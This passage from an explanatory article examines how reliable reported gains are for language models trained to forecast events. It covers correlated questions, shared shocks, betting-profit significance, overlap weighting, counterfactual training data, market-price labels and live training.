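| Gain after the allowance, in standard errors | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The best checkpoint was also the last one, so someone who had decided in advance to keep the last checkpoint wouldn't need the allowance for the number of checkpoints tried. But Thinking Machines also used the reasoning-effort settings that worked best in its own trials, and it doesn't say how many it tried or on which questions. If it compared them on the validation set, the allowance should cover those settings too.

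The true number of events may also be smaller, because the recipe scores at most 256 of the 1,180 validation questions by default, and these may not cover all 207 events. With only 100 events, the full gain would be 2.0 standard errors if they were independent and 1.1 with the correlation. The published reward averages over questions, so an event with many markets affects it more than it affects this calculation.

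The other model in the recipe, GLM-5.3, improved more, from 0.7952 to 0.8475. Under the same assumptions, that gain is 5.0 standard errors if events are independent and 2.2 if they are correlated. This is stronger evidence that training helped, but the two runs aren't independent evidence, because both models trained on the same events and forecast the same validation questions. If what they learned from the training questions happened to suit the validation months, both would benefit.

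### How solid is a $52 profit?

Paleka and colleagues recommend that forecasters who do well on the standard scores also report their advantage over other forecasters, for example as market profits. In Turtel and colleagues' betting simulation, the trained model bought a "yes" share when its forecast was above the market price and a "no" share when it was below, paying an extra cent per share for costs. It made $52 on $433 of bets, a 12% return.

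Turtel and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for this total, but we can estimate one. If the market price is right on average, the profit on each bet differs from its expected value by the gap between the outcome and the price. The mean squared gap is the market's Brier score, 0.151. For 1,265 independent bets, the standard error of the total is √(1,265 × 0.151), or about $14. The table shows how the standard error grows if the profits on different bets are correlated.

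| Average correlation between bets | Standard error of total profit | $52 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 | 3.8 |
| 0.001 | $21 | 2.5 |
| 0.005 | $37 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | $51 | 1.0 |

An average correlation between bets of just over 0.002 is enough to make the profit statistically insignificant at the usual 5% level. Nobody has published the actual correlation. It could be close to zero if the model bet on yes about as often as on no, because a shock that hurt some bets would help others. It would be higher if the model mostly bet on one side.

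Turtel and colleagues don't state the length of the test window, which would help to judge this. If most of the questions come from February 2025, like the published examples, they cover only the first weeks of a new US administration. They also mention no adjustment for related questions in any of their confidence intervals. In their most striking trading result, on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, with an interval from 8.0 to 15.7. If those questions shared a cause, an adjusted interval would be wider.

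Part of the profit may have little to do with training, since every model in the simulation made money, even the untrained one, although the two trained models made the most. The trained model's lead over OpenAI's o1 was $13. In the earlier version of the paper, which used about 3,300 questions, the lead was $35, with a 95% interval of $2 to $69. If the lead varies as much per question in the final test, its standard error is about $10 or $11, so a $13 lead could easily be luck even if the questions are independent.

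### What one test period cannot show

A simple model explains why better formulas can't solve the whole problem. In period t, a model's measured advantage is

advantage = m + uₜ + noise,

where m is its long-run advantage and uₜ is the part that depends on that period's events. The scores on individual questions show how large the noise is. But all the questions in one period have the same uₜ, so a researcher can't separate it from m or estimate how much it varies. The information isn't in the data, and no correction can put it there.

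The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) fails on the hidden coin for this reason. Suppose the coin lands heads, and a forecaster gives 2/3 to each of 1,000 questions while the baseline gives 1/2. The forecaster's average improvement is 0.028 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.157, so its ratio is 0.177. Assume it was the best of 100 variants whose ratios varied only as much as expected from ordinary noise. The bar is 0.080, and the DSR is 0.998. The forecaster passes easily, although its forecasts are worse than the baseline in the long run.

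The DSR could give some warning if some variants favoured heads and others favoured tails. Those that favoured tails would do badly, which would widen the spread s and raise the threshold. But variants trained on the same heads period probably all favour heads, so their results would be similar and the threshold would stay low.

The probability of backtest overfitting has the same weakness. Suppose the three forecasters from the contest answer thousands of questions in one heads period, and the researcher cuts the period into blocks. The forecaster who says 2/3 does best in both halves of every split, so the estimated probability of overfitting is zero. Now suppose the data cover ten periods, five with heads and five with tails, and each period is a block. Of the 252 ways to choose five blocks, 52 include at least four periods of one kind. In those cases the researcher selects a forecaster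 who bet on that kind, and that forecaster comes last in the other half, so the estimate rises to 21%. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their method can account for a change in conditions only if the change occurs within the data.

Testing on several periods shows how much results vary between periods, but a few periods give only a rough estimate. If a researcher has one average result per period, a 95% confidence interval based on two periods extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the mean. With four periods it extends 3.2, and with ten it extends 2.3. Trying many models weakens the evidence, because one of them may do well in every period by luck. If 32 models each guess at random on one coin flip per period for five periods, there is a 64% chance that at least one is right all five times.

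The periods must also have different shocks. Paleka and colleagues point out that this requires changing the as-of dates as well as the dates on which questions resolve. For example, a researcher could test a model on questions that resolve in early 2025 and again on questions that resolve later that year. If all the as-of dates are in September 2024, both tests depend on who wins the same presidential election, so a model that bet on the right candidate would do well on both.

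A researcher with only one test period can use other data to estimate how much a new model's lead would vary between periods, such as how much older models' leads varied from quarter to quarter. This is better than assuming no variation, but the new model may react differently to events.

### When paired comparisons remove the shock

Researchers usually compare models on the same questions, which removes much of the noise the models share. In Turtel and colleagues' earlier version, the Brier scores of two trained models each had an interval of about ±0.007, but the interval for the difference between them was only ±0.004. Comparing them on separate sets of questions would have given an interval of about ±0.010. Using the same questions therefore narrowed the interval as much as using separate sets about six times as large would have.

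So the calculations for the Tinker recipe and the betting profit may exaggerate the danger. But subtracting one score from another may leave some of a shock's effect, and algebra shows how much. The improvement over the baseline on one question is

D = b² − p² + 2(p − b)y.

The outcome matters only through the last term. If a shock raises the chance of yes by δ, it changes the expected improvement by 2(p − b)δ. Over many questions, the model's lead therefore changes by

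2 × average of (p − b)δ.

This average is zero if the model's disagreements with the baseline are unrelated to whether the shock makes yes more or less likely on each question. For example, a trained model might read the rules more carefully and give higher forecasts than the baseline on some questions and lower ones on others. A political shock that raises the chance of yes equally on both kinds of question would leave the model's lead almost unchanged, even if the increase were large.

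Pairing doesn't help if the disagreements follow the shock. In the hidden-coin model, a forecast of 2/3 is always 1/6 above the baseline of 1/2, and the coin moves every event's probability up or down by 1/6. The forecast's lead over the baseline therefore rises or falls by 2 × 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.056, which is twice the average loss from using the wrong forecast.

Training on a single period tends to produce this kind of disagreement. A model that has learned that announced tariffs usually take effect will give higher forecasts than its untrained version on every tariff question, and will score worse on all of them at once if that stops being true. Comparing the two versions on the same questions would not remove that shared loss from the result.

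A researcher can also use the formula to estimate the exposure before any of the questions resolve, because p and b are already known. Suppose the trained model's forecasts on a group of policy questions are on average 5 points higher than the baseline's, and a change of policy could raise or lower the chance of yes by 20 points on all of them. The model's lead on that group could then rise or fall by 0.02, which is about two thirds of the gain in the Tinker recipe's Qwen run. Readers can't make this calculation for the recipe's own results because the individual forecasts aren't published.

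## Which changes to questions, weights and rewards help?

Researchers can change what the model learns, not just correct a score after training. They can give related questions less weight, add questions from other periods, reward the model for matching something other than the outcome, or train it on events that haven't happened yet. Each change may help with ordinary noise, common shocks or leakage, but a change that helps with one often does nothing about the others.

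### Giving overlapping questions less weight

López de Prado compares overlapping financial data to blood samples in a cholesterol study where someone has spilled blood from each tube into the next nine. Tube 10 then contains blood from patients 1 to 10, and nobody can tell whose diet explains its cholesterol reading. Purging removes overlaps between training and test examples, but not among the training examples.

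His remedy measures how much each example's time span overlaps with those of other examples. Let cₜ be the number of examples whose spans include time step t. An example's uniqueness at that step is 1/cₜ, and its average uniqueness is the mean of 1/cₜ over its span.

Mlfin.py's *Data Sampling*, a guide to a software library for these methods, works through a case with three examples and six time steps. If the examples were forecasting questions and each step were a week, the calculation would be:

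| Question | Weeks covered | Questions open in each of those weeks | Average uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | (½ + 1)/2 = 0.75 |
| C | 5, 6 | 1, 1 | 1 |

A researcher can use these numbers as training weights. If ten more questions covered the same two weeks as C, each of the eleven would have a weight of 1/11, and together they would count as one question.

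The sequential bootstrap uses the same measure to choose a training sample. It draws one question at a time, with replacement, and favours questions that overlap little with those already drawn. Each of the three questions has a one-third chance of being drawn first. Suppose B is drawn. If drawn next, A would have a uniqueness of 5/6, B 1/2 and C 1. Dividing each value by the total gives A a 36% chance of being drawn second, B 21% and C 43%. If C is drawn second, A has a 45% chance in the third draw, and B and C have 27% each.

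Three sequential draws have a 37% chance of including all three questions, compared with 22% for ordinary random draws. The gain can be small when the data has little overlap. On a larger dataset, Mlfin.py reports an average uniqueness of 0.99 for a sequential sample of 50 examples and 0.95 for an ordinary one.

Both methods measure overlap by dates, which makes sense when all the examples follow the same share price but works poorly for forecasting questions. A question about a chess rating and one about tariffs may cover the same week and have nothing in common. Two tariff questions six months apart count as unique, even if the same president decides both. A researcher would need to replace the dates with a list of the events that each question depends on.

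López de Prado's full weights also depend on the size of the price moves during each example. Large moves matter most to a trader, but in a forecasting dataset a similar rule could give extra weight to questions decided by a market crash, which would partly undo the correction for overlap.

Weighting events equally helps most when one event supplies most of the data. Suppose 1,000 hidden-coin questions come from eleven flips, with 900 from the first flip and ten from each of the others. Training raises the expected Brier score in a new period by 0.023 if every question counts equally, but by only 0.004 if every flip does.

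The drawback of this weighting is that the model learns little from the 900 questions, even about things the coin doesn't affect. For example, the weighted set contains only as much evidence about how much strict rules lower the chance of yes as about 120 equally weighted questions would. Weighting also doesn't help if all the questions come from a single flip, because they all get the same weight and the model still learns to forecast 2/3.

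### Removing similar questions

*FutureWorld* reduces overlap by dropping questions. The system sorts each day's questions into subjects by keyword. It then converts each question and its description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Within each subject, it groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are questions to keep, and picks one question from each cluster. One of its questions asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain day. Similar questions about other ranges would probably end up in the same cluster.

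If the average correlation between outcomes were 0.01, a full day's 2,000 or so questions would be worth 95 independent ones, and a random 500 of them would be worth 83. Dropping three quarters of the questions would therefore save a lot of computation and lose little evidence. If the 500 were instead chosen in a way that halved the average correlation, they would be worth 143 independent questions, more than the full set.

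Nobody seems to have measured how much the selection lowers the correlation, or compared training with and without it. Questions in different clusters can still share a cause.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the correlations between events and choosing questions about events that are only weakly correlated. This could work for economic indicators, which have decades of data, but it is harder for new political questions, which have no such history.

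### Finding more periods

Training on more periods reduces the effect of a shock. In the hidden-coin model, the expected loss due to the coin falls from 0.014 with two training periods to 0.003 with ten. Using an older language model could provide the extra periods, because more past events fall after its knowledge cutoff.

That gain of 0.011 is small compared with the differences between generations of models. Lee and colleagues cite *ForecastBench* results in which early models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had Brier scores above 0.2, while GPT-4o scored 0.133 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122. Going back a generation would worsen the Brier score by several times as much as the extra periods would improve it. Even the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is as large as the gain. Using an older model to get more periods is more worthwhile when the coin has a larger effect or the older model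 is nearly as good. Existing models built with fixed early cutoffs are much smaller, so using them would worsen the score even more.

Another option is to keep the new model and train it on older events that it recalls poorly. Lee and colleagues point out that a model may recall two facts but not how they compare. They describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Untrained systems did no better than guessing, although they could recall information about the individual papers. After training on 7,000 pairs of ideas, a model that could look up earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff.

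Lee and colleagues propose questions that compare products released at the same time, companies with similar backgrounds, or the future citation counts of papers. Such comparisons may also reduce the effect of common shocks. For example, a market fall that lowers two share prices equally doesn't change which one does better.

The 509 *ForecastBench* questions about individual share prices were worth about 5.5 independent ones under the earlier assumptions. If all shares were equally volatile and equally correlated, 254 questions comparing separate pairs of shares would be worth 254 independent ones. In practice, some correlation would remain because shocks affect shares differently. A pandemic, for example, hurts airlines more than software companies. The model would also learn nothing about whether the whole market will rise.

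Lee and colleagues say it is still an open question whether training on events the model recalls poorly improves forecasting in general. Such events are also hard to identify. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 could often pick the right answer even when it had responded that it did not know, so a researcher should test the model's recall with multiple-choice questions. Even weak recall matters, because the Brier reward reinforces recall most strongly when it first appears.

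### Inventing different outcomes

Lee and colleagues also propose training on counterfactual events, in which history turns out differently. Their example is SpaceX's third Starship launch in March 2024, which they treat as a success. The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Find a date when the outcome was still uncertain, for example when the model gives success a 60% chance.
2. Keep the real news up to that date, then have a language model write later articles, in order of time, that lead to a failed launch.
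3. Ask for a forecast on a date between the split and the outcome, and show the model the real articles followed by the invented ones.

They suggest using the model's own probabilities to choose the events, so that the invented outcomes distort the overall frequencies as little as possible.

This makes memory unreliable. Suppose 60% of the versions end in success and the articles so far don't reveal which version they come from. A model that has memorized the real launch and forecasts 99% has an expected Brier score of 0.39, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.24. Training would therefore discourage recall. Lee and colleagues cite related work on question answering in which training on altered documents made models rely more on the text they retrieved.

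Counterfactual events could also include shocks that didn't happen, such as a different election result, but these would not be new evidence about the world. If the model wrongly believes that a launch has a 60% chance, training on outcomes invented at that rate will reinforce the mistake. The model could also learn to recognize invented articles and forecast the opposite of what it remembers. Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the articles are consistent and match the style of real news, but they haven't tested the procedure.

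### Using the market price as a baseline

A reward could measure how much the model improves on the market price m:

reward = (m − y)² − (p − y)².

The first term is the same whatever the model forecasts, so the best forecast is still the true probability, even though this sounds like a way to reward the model only for what traders missed. In GRPO, the term cancels completely. If the SpaceX market had stood at 60%, the yes outcome would have added 0.16 to every rollout's reward and to the group's mean, so all the advantages would have stayed the same.

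A fixed baseline can reduce noise in algorithms that don't subtract a group mean, and it makes scores on easy and hard questions easier to compare. It doesn't remove the effect of a shock that traders didn't foresee. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and the market gives each of 100 policy questions a 50% chance. If 80% of the questions would resolve yes under the first candidate and 20% under the second, 50% is the correct price. After the first candidate wins, the outcomes average 30 points above the prices.

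These errors mostly share a cause and push the model in the same direction. A model that sees the market prices and trains on the outcomes could learn to add 30 points to the price of every similar question. If the other candidate wins next time, this correction will make its forecasts much worse than the market's.

### Training on the price itself

The price can instead replace the outcome as the target. Lee and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified version of the SpaceX question. The forecast is due in December, a test flight in February succeeds or fails, and the final outcome comes in March. If the test has a probability π of success, and the final chance of yes is β after a success and α after a failure, the December probability is

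P = (1 − π)α + πβ.

With π = 1/2, α = 1/3 and β = 2/3, this is the hidden coin. A good December price is 1/2, a good February price is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the outcome is 0 or 1. Now suppose that 1,000 questions depend on the same test. If traders price them perfectly, the error in the average label has these variances:

| Label | From ordinary noise | From the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in March | 0.0002 | 0.028 |
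| Price in February, after the test | 0 | 0.028 |
| Price in December, before the test | 0 | 0 |

The December price removes the shock even with one period, because traders have averaged over both results. The February price removes only the ordinary noise.

Lee and colleagues conclude that early prices are better labels than outcomes when there are few similar events, and worse when there are many. In some of their simulations, an intermediate price is the best label. But each simulated event has its own test result, so the simulations don't cover cases where one test result decides many questions.

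The disadvantage is that the model also learns the market's mistakes. A compromise is to penalize the distance from both the outcome and the price:

penalty = λ(p − y)² + (1 − λ)(p − m)².

If λ is 0.2, a heads period moves the hidden-coin forecast only from 0.50 to 0.53, and the expected loss in a new period is 0.001 instead of 0.028. But if the market were always ten percentage points too low, the model would correct only two of them. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar penalty that uses a different measure of distance and gives less weight to prices from markets with few participants. They also describe a method by Halawi and colleagues, which accepts forecasts between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

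Levy trained three small Qwen models to match Polymarket prices, using short news summaries. He scored them by negative cross-entropy, a logarithmic score that is better when closer to zero:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | – |

All three models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training, but the scores measure agreement with the market, not accuracy about outcomes. The largest model did no better than the other two, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. In one case, the summary wrongly stated that a market on the end of a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had resolved yes. The model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

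A summary can also leak a price label by quoting it. Levy found the exact price or a close figure in eight of 1,024 summaries. He calculates that these summaries could change the difference between two models' scores by at most 0.04, much less than the trained models' lead.

Levy later reported that training on prices from heavily traded markets quickly improves forecasts on those questions but generalizes poorly to other kinds of questions. Popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, and he suspects the model learns to look for someone else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself. This doesn't work on questions few people have discussed.

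### Worlds with known probabilities

A simulation can give the exact probability without a market's errors. In Levy's school mathematics experiment, training on the answers themselves beat training on random yes-or-no draws by about four times the standard deviation between runs.

Levy concludes that models can probably learn from either kind of label, but that known probabilities make training faster by orders of magnitude. The experiment didn't measure this speed directly, but the claim is plausible because a probability label gives the model a number it would otherwise have to estimate from many outcomes. Estimating a probability near 50% takes 100 independent outcomes for a standard error of five percentage points, and 2,500 for a standard error of one.

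The experiment probably exaggerates the disadvantage of outcomes, because Levy kept the division by the standard deviation.

To study common shocks, a researcher could add a hidden coin to such a simulation and vary how many questions depend on each flip. Because the true probabilities are known, the researcher could then check whether weighting or a different reward reduces overfitting. The training label would have to be the probability before the flip, because training on the probability after it would still lead the model to forecast 2/3 in a heads period.

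Simulated questions are easy to produce, have no real outcomes to leak and can cover any number of periods. But they include only the shocks the researcher thought of. A model that learns to estimate probabilities in a simulation may still misjudge whether a real bill will pass, and Levy's experiment didn't test whether the skill carries over to real events.

### Training on live questions

Live training removes look-ahead leakage because its questions are about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters this way. At 20:00 each day, the system collects questions that should resolve the next day. The model makes four forecasts per question and must search the web at least once before each. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts with the negative Brier score and updates the model.

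Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration improved for all three models on the fixed set of 500 test questions. The models improved on most subjects, so no single topic explains the gains. But all the test forecasts came from one day, so any shock that day affected the whole test.

The trained models also improved on a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The improvement over five days is encouraging but imprecise, because the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day and its scores vary widely. GPT-5.4 scored 47 out of 100 on 3 May 2026 and 22 two days later.

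Over five days of observation, the system had to discard 36% of questions because it couldn't find the answers in time. This could bias the training data if some answers are easier to confirm than others. For example, if 40% of events happen, and the system finds every yes answer but only half of the no answers, about 57% of the remaining questions would have resolved yes.

The models can also find betting odds in their search results. Using these odds is legitimate, but the reward can't show whether the model has learned to weigh evidence or to look up the odds. *FutureWorld* leaves this question for future work.

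The greatest limit is the short period the questions cover. At 500 questions a day, with 36% discarded, eight days provide about 2,570 training questions. Those days include only five or six trading days and usually no change of government. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 past questions with as-of dates spread over 214 days. The table shows how many independent questions each set would be worth if a hidden coin affected every question, for different intervals between flips.

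| Time between flips | Live, 8 days | Past events, 214 days |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 70 | 1,440 |
| One month | 9 | 62 |
| Longer than the whole training period | 9 | 9 |

This assumes that each question depends on only one flip, which is a simplification for the longer questions in *Future-as-Label*. Live training can eventually cover many short-lived shocks, such as daily market moves and weather changes, but it can't make elections or recessions happen more often.

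Training improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' model by 27% on Metaculus questions from after its training period. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the score by only 3%. This suggests that training on past events can work well when researchers control the dates carefully. No published experiment has trained the same model both ways and compared the results.

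Live training also favours short questions. All the questions in *FutureWorld*'s training were due to resolve within about a day, so its results don't show whether the models got better at forecasting several months ahead. A system could store forecasts for longer questions, but by the time the rewards arrived, the model might have changed so much that it would no longer give the answers being rewarded.
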